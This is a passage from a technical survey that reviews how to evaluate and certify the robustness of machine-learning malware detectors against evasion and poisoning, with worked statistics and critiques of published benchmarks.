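| KDE | 5.53% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | 4.28% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN+ | 6.22% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

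KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN each add a detector of altered apps to an ordinary network. Attacks evaded all four in over 90% of cases by changing ten or fewer features, and in every case by changing 20. The undefended network did about as badly. All four also had more false positives than the undefended network, so comparing them at equal false positive rates would only make them look worse. These detectors therefore added almost nothing against an attacker who knew about them.

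Adversarial training helps, but how much is harder to measure. AT-MaxMA cut the attack success rate at ten changes from 94.75% to 23.32%, but it also flagged three times as many legitimate apps as the undefended network. Some of the gain might disappear if both flagged 9.61% of legitimate apps. Comparing AT-MaxMA with PAD-SMA is fairer because their false positive rates were similar. AT-MaxMA was clearly harder to evade with up to 50 changes, while PAD-SMA was only slightly harder to evade with no limit. All these attacks changed feature values without building apps, so a real attacker might need more changes.

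### Errors in judging adversarial training

Adversarial training is especially easy to misjudge because the evaluator has to separate its effect from what the model could already do. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* examined this problem with the Rubik framework. The researchers trained more than 1,000 Android malware classifiers and ran more than 3,000 evaluations, which took over six months. They identified four questionable assumptions.

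The first is that detection under attack is enough to compare training methods. If Rᵥ is the percentage of attacked samples that the ordinary model still detects, and Rₕ the percentage that the hardened one detects, Rubik uses

relative robustness = 100 × (Rₕ − Rᵥ) / (100 − Rᵥ)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. Suppose training raises detection under attack from 60% to 80% for one classifier and from 10% to 55% for another. Relative robustness is 50 in both cases, so the training was equally effective by this measure. A buyer should still prefer the first classifier, which misses 20% of the attacked malware instead of 45%. The formula is useful for judging a training method but not for choosing a product.

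The second assumption, that an attacker with full knowledge of the model is always the worst case, did not hold in Rubik's tests. The tests used two attacks that respect the limits of real apps: PK-Greedy, the fully informed attack from Pierazzi's team, and EvadeDroid, which needs no knowledge of the model. A neural network trained on PK-Greedy's samples gained 63.6% robustness against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on samples from JSMA, an attack that only changes feature values, gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. The uninformed attacker can do better because the two attacks change apps in different ways. If both attackers had the same set of changes and searched equally well, knowledge could only help. An evaluator who tests one fully informed attack has tested only one set of changes and should add attacks that use others.

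Third, researchers often assume that repeating an experiment and averaging makes the result reliable. The Rubik team recommend fixing the random seeds instead, because repetition takes too many resources at this scale and doesn't remove all the randomness. A fixed seed lets others reproduce a result, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. In the team's own data, a decision tree's detection under attack fell from 58.1% to 18.8% and then rose to 49.2% as the training limit increased from 50 to 55 to 60 changed features. With one seed, nobody can tell whether the limit or chance caused the dip. Repeating only the few experiments that support the main conclusion would be a reasonable compromise.

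The last assumption, that an altered app is realistic as long as it still works, leaves out the other constraints Pierazzi's team set out, such as surviving preprocessing.

### Which samples to attack

The Rubik team attacked 1,000 malicious apps that the classifier had already detected. This makes sense for testing one model, since a sample that already evades detection needs no attack, but like relative recall loss, it can make comparisons between models misleading.

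Suppose models X and Y face the same 100 malicious files. X detects 95 of them, and the attack then gets 38 of those past it, a success rate of 40%. Y detects 60, and the attack gets 18 of those past it, a success rate of 30%. X still detects more files under attack, 57 compared with Y's 42, even though the lower success rate makes Y look stronger. Y's rate is lower partly because it excludes the 40 files that Y missed from the start, which may well be the easiest to disguise.

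*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* gives one remedy, which is to attack only the malicious files that every model detects. If model j has score sⱼ and threshold tⱼ, this common set is

C = all malicious x with sⱼ(x) ≥ tⱼ for every model j

and each model's success rate is the number of files in C that evade it, divided by the size of C. If X detects all 60 of Y's files, the common set is those 60. X detects only 35 files outside the set, so at least 3 of its 38 losses fall inside. Its success rate on the common set could then be anything from 5% to 63%, and the original 40% doesn't indicate where in that range it lies.

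The common set makes the comparison fair, but it isn't a representative sample of malware. It over-represents files that are easy to recognise, which are probably also harder to disguise, so success rates on it are likely to be too low for malware in general. The weakest model largely determines which files are included, so adding one poor detector can change every other model's score and leave few files to attack. With nine detectors, the common set in the drift study ranged from 54 to 541 files, depending on the month and the false positive rate. The selection also removes the 35 files that only X detects, which are X's main advantage.

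An evaluator should therefore report two figures for each model. The attack success rate on the common set, reported with the size of the set, shows which model is easier to evade on the same files. The share of all malicious files that the model still detects under attack is more useful to a buyer. That share is 57% for X and 42% for Y.

### Confidence intervals

Small sets also leave a lot to chance. For a success rate p measured on n samples, the 95% Wilson interval runs from the lower to the upper value of

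[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval is 31% to 50% for X's 38 successes in 95 and 20% to 43% for Y's 18 in 60. These overlap so much that Y's apparent advantage could easily be due to chance. The formula also works when no attack succeeds. If none of 50 files evades, the upper limit is still 7%, so "no evasions" in a small test is weak evidence that a classifier resists attacks well. Scano and colleagues found that 28 of 50 AdvDroidZero apps still worked, a proportion with an interval of 42% to 69%. The corrected success rate of 48% could therefore be from about 36% to 58%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 84%.

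When two models are tested on the same files, comparing the results file by file is more sensitive than comparing overall evasion rates. Suppose 12 files evade only the first model and 3 evade only the second. If the models were equally easy to evade, each of these 15 files would be equally likely to evade either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

These calculations treat the samples as independent. Malware comes in families of near-copies, which tend to evade detection or get caught together, so the true uncertainty is usually larger. The interval also applies only to the attack that produced the data, so a better attack could exceed Y's upper limit of 43%.

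### A one-step attack that beat an iterative one

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study of Windows malware, shows how these problems can combine. The researchers trained a random forest on 9,693 programs from the EMBER collection, using 30 features, and tested it on 1,195 others. They used transfer attacks, which they developed against a small neural network trained on the forest's outputs and then ran against the forest.

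Alevcan and colleagues compared two attacks. FGSM takes one step, moving every feature by the full budget ε (measured in standard deviations of that feature) in the direction that increases the stand-in's error. PGD takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time, which normally makes it the stronger attack. FGSM's best success rate was 52.9%, at ε = 0.15, and PGD's was 45.2%, at ε = 0.20. They conclude that PGD fits its changes too closely to the stand-in, so fewer of them work on the forest.

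The stand-in is the main reason not to generalise this result. It classified only 74% of the test files correctly, compared with 88.2% for the forest. The ten steps may have exploited mistakes that the forest doesn't share, which is what Pintor and colleagues' fifth warning sign is meant to catch. PGD might have won with a better stand-in. The result therefore applies to this pair of models, and testing several stand-ins would show whether it holds more widely.

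PGD also made smaller changes. At ε = 0.10, the straight-line length of its changes was 78% of FGSM's. FGSM would make changes of that length at a budget of about 0.078, where interpolating between the published results gives it a success rate of about 40%, compared with PGD's 36.2% at ε = 0.10. Matching the lengths reduces the gap from 9 percentage points to about 4, so much of FGSM's advantage at ε = 0.10 comes from making larger changes.

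The published figures don't support the explanation about overfitting very well either. Alevcan and colleagues define a transfer score:

transfer score = success rate on the target / success rate on the stand-in

Dividing each published success rate on the forest by its transfer score gives a success rate on the stand-in of about 66%, for both attacks at all eight budgets. But if PGD had fitted the stand-in too closely, it should have beaten FGSM there. A constant rate also conflicts with the paper's statement that success on the stand-in rises with the budget. If the 66% figure is right, the transfer score is just the success rate on the forest divided by 0.66 and adds no information.

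The success rate counts every test file that the forest gets wrong after the attack, including the 11.8% it got wrong beforehand. At the smallest budget, FGSM's success rate is 18.9%, so most of its successes may have needed no attack. This inflates both attacks' rates by about the same amount, so it doesn't explain why FGSM did better than PGD. About half of the test files are legitimate, and the rate also counts it as a success when the forest newly flags one of these, which is no use to a malware author. The forest's recall is a better measure. At ε = 0.15, it fell from 0.893 to 0.475 under FGSM and to 0.564 under PGD, so FGSM got 47% of the previously detected malware through and PGD 37%.

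Those percentages were measured on lists of feature values, not on programs. The attacks moved features such as the number of sections by fractions of a standard deviation, without checking that any file could have the resulting values. For example, a tree might separate files with five sections from files with six at a threshold of 5.5. An attack could cross it by moving the count from 6 to 5.4, but no program has 5.4 sections. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results an upper-bound estimate of how well the attacks transfer. But their transfer attack could also miss evasions that a direct search of the forest would find, so 52.9% is not a reliable upper or lower limit on what a real attacker could do. The ranking of the two attacks could also change if the features had to match real files, since rounding features to 0 or 1 weakened some Android attacks far more than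 others.

Their resilience index combines several measures into a score out of 100:

index = 100 × [0.4 × A′/A + 0.4 × (1 − ASR) + 0.2 × (DER + 100)/200]

A and A′ are the forest's accuracy before and after the attack, ASR is the attack success rate, and DER is the change in how often a separate anomaly detector flags the samples. Because ASR here is the share of all files the forest misclassifies, 1 − ASR equals A′. The index therefore counts accuracy under attack twice, giving that one measurement 80% of the weight.

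The published index values don't match the formula. With the paper's own inputs at ε = 0.15, the index comes to about 47 under FGSM and 55 under PGD, but the paper gives 54.99 and 49.76. The published values therefore make the forest look more resilient to FGSM, even though FGSM did it more damage. The published DER of −33.31 also doesn't match its formula, which takes the difference between two detection rates. Those rates are 22.72% and 34.06%, so the DER should be −11.34 percentage points; −33.31 is roughly the relative change. The index isn't a sound basis for comparing detectors until these discrepancies are resolved, and the recall figures are more informative even then.

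The Wilson intervals for the two best results don't overlap (50% to 56% for FGSM and 42% to 48% for PGD), so chance in the choice of test files is not the main problem. The published significance tests are less convincing because they treat the eight budgets as separate observations, although all eight use the same files, forest and stand-in. A file-by-file comparison of the two attacks would be the right test, but it still wouldn't show what happens with a newly trained stand-in, because the study used a single seed for every random choice.

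Alevcan and colleagues prefer one-step attacks for large-scale testing of deployed detectors because these attacks take little computation. That makes sense for a first pass, since failing a one-step attack is enough to show that a detector is weak. But their whole pipeline runs in under 15 minutes on ordinary hardware, so an evaluator who wants a resilience figure can easily run both attacks and should count a sample as evading if either one succeeds.

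## Proving a minimum level of resistance

Attacks can only set an upper limit, ê(x), on a sample's minimum evasion effort, e(x). A certificate adds a lower one. If someone has proved that no permitted change within a budget c(x) alters the verdict, then

c(x) < e(x) ≤ ê(x)

If a proof rules out evasion with three or fewer changed features and an attack succeeds with twelve, the smallest number of changes that evades the classifier is between four and twelve. No later attack can invalidate the proof, because it covers every change within the limit, including those nobody has tried.

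For linear models, the bound from Demontis's team is already a certificate. One division is enough to show that evading detector B takes at least four changes. Certifying trees and neural networks takes more work.

Certified accuracy at budget B is the share of test samples that the classifier labels correctly and whose verdict provably cannot change within B. For malware, a plot of this share against B lies on or below the true security evaluation curve, so the true curve lies between this plot and the one measured with attacks. However, a certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable. A detector that flags everything has perfect certified accuracy on malware, so certified figures also need to be reported with a false positive rate.

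### Exact search on tree ensembles

For trees, a solver can sometimes compute e(x) itself. A tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so the number of cases is finite.

Suppose a detector adds the outputs of two decision trees and flags any file that scores 0 or more. The first tree gives +2 to files with six or more sections and −1 to the rest. The second gives +1 to files with at least four sections and fewer than ten imported functions, and −2 to the rest. A malicious file has eight sections and three imported functions, and adding or removing a section or an imported function counts as one change.

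| Sections | Imported functions | Score | Cost to get there | Evades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | Under 10 | 3 | 0 | No |
| 4 or 5 | Under 10 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Under 4 | Under 10 | −3 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 or more | 10 or more | 0 | 7 | No |
| 4 or 5 | 10 or more | −3 | 10 | Yes |
| Under 4 | 10 or more | −3 | 12 | Yes |

The easiest evasion takes an effort of 5, so no change that takes 4 or less can work. If the attacker can't remove sections, only the two rows with six or more sections remain. Neither is an evasion, so the effort needed to evade detection with this file is infinite.

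A real ensemble has far too many combinations to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The steps are:

1. Create a yes-or-no variable for each distinct test in the trees, such as "fewer than six sections".
2. Add rules that keep the answers consistent. A file with fewer than four sections also has fewer than six.
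3. Create a variable for each leaf, and require each tree to have exactly one active leaf, the one that its tests lead to.
4. Require the active leaves' values to add up to a score on the other side of the threshold.
5. Minimise the cost of the change, written as a weighted sum of the yes-or-no variables.

The solver divides the problem into branches and drops a branch once it can prove that the branch contains nothing better than the best solution found so far. When it finishes, the answer is exact. The solver can minimize the number of changed features, a distance or a sum of separate costs, and Chen and colleagues used this method to find the lowest-cost evasions of their Twitter spam models. Extra rules can describe dependencies, such as requiring exactly one of several features to be present.

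Unless P = NP, no method can quickly determine for every tree ensemble whether an evading input exists. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by turning each clause of a logical formula into a tree that gives +1 if the clause is true and a large negative value if it is false. Finding an input with a positive total then means finding one that makes every clause true, which is the Boolean satisfiability problem.

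Their experiments used images of handwritten digits, not security data, and the models had to tell 2 from 6. They measured how much an image had to change to fool each model, using 100 images that every model classified correctly. A boosted ensemble and a random forest had test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, about as good as any other model. Yet smaller changes fooled these two than the other models, by all four measures of change.

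The comparison with linear models is sound, because the solver also found the exact minimum change needed to evade them. For a neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use ordinary attacks, which give only an upper limit on that minimum. The support vector machine looked hardest to evade, but this could be partly because the attack on it was worse at finding small changes.

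They also hardened the boosted trees by training them on more than 11 million altered images. The solver was still running after a day on one of these problems, so they reported the best evasions it had found within an hour. The hardened model appeared harder to evade than any other by number of changed pixels, but it was easier to evade than the original trees by the three other measures. A solver of this kind also keeps a proven lower limit as it works, so an evaluator who stops it early can still report a certificate, though a weaker one.

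### Robustness for nearby inputs

Even an exact minimum applies only to the sample that the evaluator tested. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, in *Beyond Robustness*, propose a stricter test that also covers similar samples. Let A(x) be the set of altered versions an attacker can make from x, and N(x) the set of samples close to x that could just as well have turned up in the test set. They define three properties:

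- A classifier is **stable** on x if it gives x and everything in A(x) the same verdict.
- It is **robust** on x if it is stable there and the verdict is correct.
- It is **resilient** on x if it is robust on x and stable on every sample in N(x).

Resilience in this sense is a share of the test set, so it doesn't measure an attacker's effort. Resilience can never exceed robustness, which can never exceed accuracy.

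Suppose a detector flags values above 10, an attacker can lower a value by 1, and nearby samples differ by up to 0.5. The detector is robust at a malicious sample of 11.2, because the attacker can only lower it to 10.2. But it isn't resilient there, because the attacker could lower a similar sample from 10.7 to 9.7 and evade detection. Resilience requires the detector to still flag nearby malicious samples after the attack, as it does at 11.6, where the lowest nearby value is 11.1 and the attacker can only lower it to 10.1.

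To check this property, Calzavara and colleagues first analyse the trees without any test data. They work out which inputs can reach each leaf, with or without an attack, and mark every region where the attacker might change the verdict. A sample passes if it is robust and its neighbourhood doesn't touch a marked region. For ensembles, the marked regions may be larger than necessary, so the result is a lower limit.

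They tested the method on three public datasets, none of them about security. The attacker could change one feature by a fixed amount. The results below are for single decision trees, on a set of RNA sequences and a set of breast cancer cases.

| Data and tree | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, depth 3 | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.637 |
| RNA, depth 5 | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.330 |
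| Breast cancer, depth 5 | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
| Breast cancer, depth 5, trained to resist attack | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 |

On the breast cancer data, training a tree against attacks raised its robustness but lowered its resilience. The published proportions are consistent with a test set of 135 samples, in which case the hardened tree is robust on four more samples and resilient on eleven fewer. The training probably put thresholds just out of the attacker's reach, so a little extra variation undid the benefit. The hardened tree's robustness was 0.793 on an unfavorable test set built from nearby samples, the same as its resilience, so the resilience figure isn't just a pessimistic estimate.

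The method is still far from able to handle a malware detector of realistic size. Analysing an ensemble of 17 trees of depth 3 took about 16 minutes on 20 processor threads. The current analysis also handles only trees that vote, not boosted ensembles like Anderson and Roth's. The size of the neighbourhood also needs justifying. A box around a list of malware features may contain points that match no program, and the next version of the same malware may lie well outside the box.

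### Votes over randomly deleted bytes

A neural network that takes raw bytes is too large for exact search, so the usual alternative is smoothing. The detector classifies many randomly damaged copies of a file and takes a vote. If the attacker changed only a few bytes, many copies will contain none of the changes.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete each byte independently with probability p. If the attacker has replaced r bytes, a copy loses all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The attack can therefore lower the share of malicious votes, μ, by at most 1 − pʳ. The majority holds if

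μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

The same formula provably works when r counts any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes. With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.9, changing 101 bytes leaves at least 50.3% of the votes malicious, while changing 102 could leave 49.97%, so the certificate covers 101 bytes. Nobody can try every possible copy, so the detector estimates μ from a sample of votes and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee then holds with a stated high probability.

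The table gives results for MalConv on one public malware dataset, where the undefended model was 98.9% accurate. The last column is the most the formula can certify even if every vote is malicious.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified change | Most the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
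| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median is always at or near the maximum, so a more confident detector would hardly raise it. Deleting more bytes raises the median but eventually reduces accuracy a lot. On a second dataset, collected from VirusTotal, deleting 99% of bytes gave the same median of 68 bytes but cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

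Operators can also lower the share of votes needed to flag a file. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, a lower threshold raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the formula, a 582-byte certificate means flagging a file when only about 5% of the votes are malicious.

An older method masks random bytes instead of deleting them. Its certificate covers only replaced bytes, not inserted or deleted ones. At equal rates of masking and deletion, it also had lower certified accuracy at every size.

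Each kind of random damage needs its own proof. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) classify damaged copies of a file's feature list and take a vote. Each copy loses 20% of the feature groups, and 10% of the remaining features get random noise. In their example, 90 malicious votes out of 100 give a lower limit of 0.78 on the true share of malicious votes, from which they calculate a certified distance of 0.23.

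But their distance formula comes from a proof that assumes noise is added to every feature. In their scheme, any given feature stays unchanged in about 72% of copies (0.8 × 0.9). If a tree has a threshold next to the file's value, a tiny change could switch about 72 of the 100 votes, more than enough to overturn a 90-to-10 majority. The certificate therefore doesn't follow from the votes. Their test on rewritten programs can't show whether the certificate holds either, because the undefended model still caught 99.80% of them.

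### Votes over chunks of the file

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) cut a file into chunks of z bytes instead of damaging it at random. They classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. The detector can examine every chunk, so the certificate holds with certainty. DRSM, an earlier defence by Saha and colleagues, also combines votes over parts of a file.

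A block of p replaced bytes can touch at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the attacker turns a malicious vote into a legitimate one, the margin shrinks by two. A new chunk with a legitimate vote shrinks it by only one. With m malicious and b legitimate votes, the verdict is safe if

- m ≥ b + 2Δ, for a replaced block
- m ≥ b + Δ, for an inserted block

Suppose a file has 20 chunks of 512 bytes, and the vote is 14 to 6 for malicious. The margin is 8, so Δ can be up to 4 for a replaced block, which can therefore be up to 1,536 bytes long. In the worst case the vote becomes 10 to 10, and the tie counts as malicious. For an inserted block, Δ can be up to 8, so the block can be up to 3,584 bytes long.

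The insertion rule works only if new content stays out of the existing chunks, so Gibert and colleagues first pad the headers and sections to fill whole chunks. Without padding, a payload could affect one more vote than the rule counts. For example, the rule would certify a file with three malicious chunks, the last half empty, against a payload of two chunks. But the payload could spill into the half-empty chunk, change its vote to legitimate and add two more legitimate votes, so the file would evade detection by three votes to two.

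Tests of the method used Windows programs of up to one megabyte. With 512-byte chunks, the defended MalConv model was 96.06% accurate without an attack, compared with 96.96% for the undefended model.

| Block size, as a share of the file | Replaced | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
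| 90% | | 43.06% |
| 100% | | 0% |

Larger chunks mostly gave weaker certificates because they leave small files with few votes. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, and a short adversarial block that spans a chunk boundary can change two of the three votes.

Gibert and colleagues also attacked a version of the random-deletion defence, and the defence did badly. However, they state that they deleted each byte with a probability of 3%, whereas the lowest rate in Huang and colleagues' results is 90%. At 3%, the formula doesn't certify even one byte. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how random deletion performs at the rates its designers recommend.

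### Certified sizes and the changes attackers make

The median certificate of 137 bytes covers about 0.06% of a file. Huang and colleagues argue that small changes still matter. They ran hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, and 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker who edits just enough to break one of those matches may well stay within the certificate. But when the researchers ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, four produced files well outside the certified distance. One of the weaker attacks that Ponte and colleagues used inserts up to 4,096 bytes, about 30 times the median certificate, and their strongest attacks insert megabytes.

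Huang and colleagues defend the number of edited bytes as a rough measure of the attacker's effort, since many attacks make their edits step by step. That is reasonable for those attacks, but a tool can append a megabyte in a single step.

Chunk certificates cover changes much closer in size to those attackers make. Gibert and colleagues attacked 500 malicious files with 10,000 bytes of added or overwritten content. The undefended MalConv detected 85.0%, while the chunk-based version had a certified accuracy of 95.4%. The chunk-based version's guaranteed minimum was therefore higher than the undefended model's detection rate against one particular attack.

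A valid certificate can still cover the wrong threat. The file with a 14 to 6 vote is safe against 1,536 replaced bytes in one block, but changing one byte in each of five chunks could shift the vote to 9 to 11 and evade detection. Huang and colleagues similarly criticise DRSM because many published attacks change bytes in more than one block.

The insertion certificate also fails once the payload is as large as the file. Against the attacker who can insert 100 kilobytes, it can only help with files larger than 100 kilobytes. This is probably a real weakness and not just a limit of the proof, since padding a small malicious program with enough ordinary content would change the vote to benign.

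An evaluator can control a certified detector's false positive rate by setting its threshold on validation files first and then computing the certificates for that threshold. Huang and colleagues' proof allows for adjustable thresholds, and the chunk-counting argument works for any required share of votes. Ponte and colleagues instead left certified detectors on simple majority voting rather than tuning them to 1% false positives, reasoning that a different threshold might interfere with the certificate.

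### A worst-case bound for tampered training data

Researchers can also prove limits on the damage from poisoning. In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) measure a learning method's resilience by the worst error an attacker could cause by replacing a given number of training samples. The error is the higher of the miss rate and the false positive rate when the classifier is trained on the tampered data and tested on the original data. The score is the maximum error over all possible original datasets and all permitted tampering. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means the attacker can make the classifier misclassify every sample of one class.

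For support vector machines and logistic regression, the score is 1 as soon as the attacker controls a single sample, because the attacker can place it far enough from the others to drag the boundary past a whole class. No linear method that Park and colleagues consider can withstand the loss of half the samples in either class. They reach that limit with a method that minimises the number of training errors while requiring the boundary to classify more than half of each class correctly.

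Suppose the two classes have n₁ and n₂ training samples, and the attacker replaces a₁ and a₂ of them, fewer than half in each case. The worst-case error of their method is then the larger of

- min(2a₁ + a₂, a₁ + (n₁ − 1)/2) / n₁
- min(a₁ + 2a₂, a₂ + (n₂ − 1)/2) / n₂

With 50 samples per class and 10 tampered in each, the bound on the error rate in each class is 30/50, or 0.6, so the classifier gets at least 40% of each class right. With 500 samples per class and the same 10 tampered in each, the bound falls to 0.06. If the attacker can tamper with 100 of each 500, it is 0.6 again. A larger training set lowers the bound only if the attacker can tamper with a smaller share of it.

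The proofs assume that a linear boundary separates the original data perfectly, which is rare in practice. The single-sample attack also needs features that can take extreme values. If a spam filter's features only record whether a word is present, the attacker can't place a sample that far away, so the result may not apply.

Park and colleagues tested the methods on heart-rhythm records, with 37 samples in one class and 49 in the other. One tampered sample gave a support vector machine an error of 1.0, compared with 0.03 for the new method. When they tampered with 16 and 21 samples, the new method's error was 0.59. The formula gives a bound of 0.92 for that case, so a better attack might raise the error considerably more than the one they tried.

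## How families of classifiers compare under attack

An evaluator comparing a tree ensemble with a neural network will seldom have certificates for both, so most comparisons between classifier families rely on attacks. A family can then look resistant only because the attack on it searched poorly. The detectors often also differ in other ways, such as the features they use or how much of each file they read. A study that varies several of these at once can't show which one made the difference.

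### Thirty Windows detectors

Ponte and colleagues trained all 30 detectors in *EXE-Bench* on the same collection of about 750,000 programs, so differences in training data can't explain differences in their results. The detectors come from six basic designs. One is a boosted tree ensemble that uses the EMBER features. The other five are neural networks that take the file's bytes as input, including ResNet18, an image classifier that treats the bytes as a greyscale picture. The remaining 24 detectors are smoothed versions of four of these networks. Each smoothed version classifies damaged copies or chunks of the file and takes a vote.

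For the attacks, Ponte and colleagues chose 5,000 programs from the test set that were not packed (compressed or encrypted), since altering packed files might corrupt them. They used three kinds of manipulation: overwriting an obsolete header at the start of the file, inserting up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section, and adding whole sections copied from legitimate programs. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful candidates, chose the content and could query the detector at most 500 times per file.

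Robustness is the normalised area under the detection curve:

R = (1/M) ∫ DR(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = M

DR(ε) is the share of altered programs within an edit distance of ε that the detector still flags. The edit distance is the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced, and M is the largest distance that any attack in the benchmark produced. (The published formula divides by all altered programs, whatever their distance. That would make the detection rate rise with the budget, so it is probably not what Ponte and colleagues computed.)

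| Detector | Input | F1 without attack | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | First 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| AvastStyleConv | First 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| ResNet18 | 256 × 256 image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Ponte and colleagues conclude that Windows malware detection still needs engineered features. The benchmark supports this only weakly, because just one of the 30 detectors uses engineered features, and it is also the only tree ensemble. Its robustness could come from the features, the trees or both. A neural network trained on the EMBER features would have helped separate the two. BBDnn also did almost as well without engineered features.

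The scores pool the results of all the attacks. A real attacker would try several and keep whichever worked, so the scores probably overstate the share of malware each detector would stop.

### How much of the file the network reads

BBDnn's result may be due more to its input window than to how well it recognises malware. It reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, so if an attack adds a megabyte of legitimate content later in the file, little or none of it reaches the model. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge this advantage.

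The robustness score increases that advantage because it gives every byte of budget equal weight. If the largest edit distance is 4 megabytes, budgets of up to 4,096 bytes make up only 0.1% of the range and barely affect the score. BBDnn did better than the boosted trees only after the attacker had injected a few megabytes. An evaluator who expects small changes should look at the left end of the curve, or plot the budget on a logarithmic scale.

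A short window isn't enough by itself to make a classifier robust. NGramConv and AvastStyleConv read a quarter as much of the file as MalConv does, yet both scored lower under attack. AvastStyleConv's low score may be partly because it was already much less accurate without an attack, but that wasn't true of NGramConv.

BBDnn's protection also depends on where in the file the changes are. Inserting up to 4,096 bytes near the start changes the part that BBDnn reads, but such small changes hardly affect the score. A fairer test would restrict the changes to the part of the file that each detector reads. The short window is also a weakness, because BBDnn can't detect malicious content after the first 100 kilobytes.

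Despite its F1 score of 0.97, ResNet18 failed against even the two smaller manipulations. Turning a file into a picture places unrelated bytes next to each other, because the end of one row has no special connection to the bytes directly below it. A short block of new bytes can disrupt the patterns the network has learned.

### Smoothed networks and the missing defences

All six smoothed versions of BBDnn were less robust than the plain network, with scores between 0.45 and 0.62. Smoothing also lowered MalConv's score from 0.18 to between 0.05 and 0.14. It raised AvastStyleConv's score from 0.01 to between 0.04 and 0.19, and it helped NGramConv in five of six cases, though NGramConv's best score was only 0.15.

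Ponte and colleagues tested the smoothed networks only on files altered to fool other detectors, because attacking the networks directly would have taken too much computation. Such transfer attacks are usually weaker, so the smoothed networks had an easier test. This makes the losses for BBDnn and MalConv more convincing and the gains for the other two less so, since a direct attack might have removed those gains.

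Unequal thresholds make the comparison somewhat uncertain, because only the plain networks had a fixed false positive rate of 1%. If majority voting produced fewer false alarms, a lower threshold would have raised the smoothed networks' detection rates, with or without an attack.

BBDnn's losses probably occur because sections copied from legitimate programs produce votes that the file is legitimate. A smoothed network classifies small or damaged views of the file, and many of those views may contain mostly copied content. This doesn't contradict the certificates, which cover smaller changes than the injections in the benchmark.

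Ponte and colleagues also left out adversarially trained detectors. The fastest published method they considered had taken 5.7 days to make three training passes over fewer than 300,000 programs, and their own training set was twice that size. Most byte networks therefore got their low scores with ordinary or smoothed training, and an adversarially trained MalConv could have done much better.

### A combined score that depends on speed

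The benchmark's overall ranking uses the average of four measures:

S = (P + T + R + I)/4

P is the F1 score on the test set, T is a similar score on later programs, R is robustness, and I is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file. The boosted trees come first with 0.86 and BBDnn second with 0.85.

This average is a poor guide to resilience. NGramConv has a combined score of 0.66 despite a robustness score of 0.06, while the random-deletion version of BBDnn has a combined score of only 0.56 despite a robustness score of 0.61. This is mainly because the random-deletion version takes about three seconds per file, which gives it an I of 0.05. If Ponte and colleagues had measured t in units of ten seconds, the same delay would have given an I of 0.74 and a combined score of about 0.73. A company that scans email attachments might accept a three-second delay, but one that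 checks every program as it opens probably would not.

Leaving out speed moves this detector from 22nd place to 4th. It is in the eighth row of the published table, which appears to be sorted by each detector's average rank on the four measures (its Friedman rank) rather than by the combined score. A position quoted from the benchmark is therefore ambiguous unless the ordering is also given.

The top of the ranking is more stable. When the average is recalculated from the published values with any one measure left out, the boosted trees and BBDnn still take the first two places. BBDnn comes first if the omitted measure is performance on later programs. Ponte and colleagues also report the correlation between the full ranking and the ranking without each measure. This correlation is only 0.34 for P, but the published scores give almost the same order with or without P, so the reported figure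 must measure something else.

### Ensembles and single models

The effect of the learning algorithm is easier to isolate when every model uses the same features. Katzir and Elovici, studying programs' recorded behaviour, described ensembles as having an "inherent resilience" that single models lack. A later comparison on malicious Python packages, which attackers upload to public repositories for programmers to install, also found ensembles more resilient than single models.

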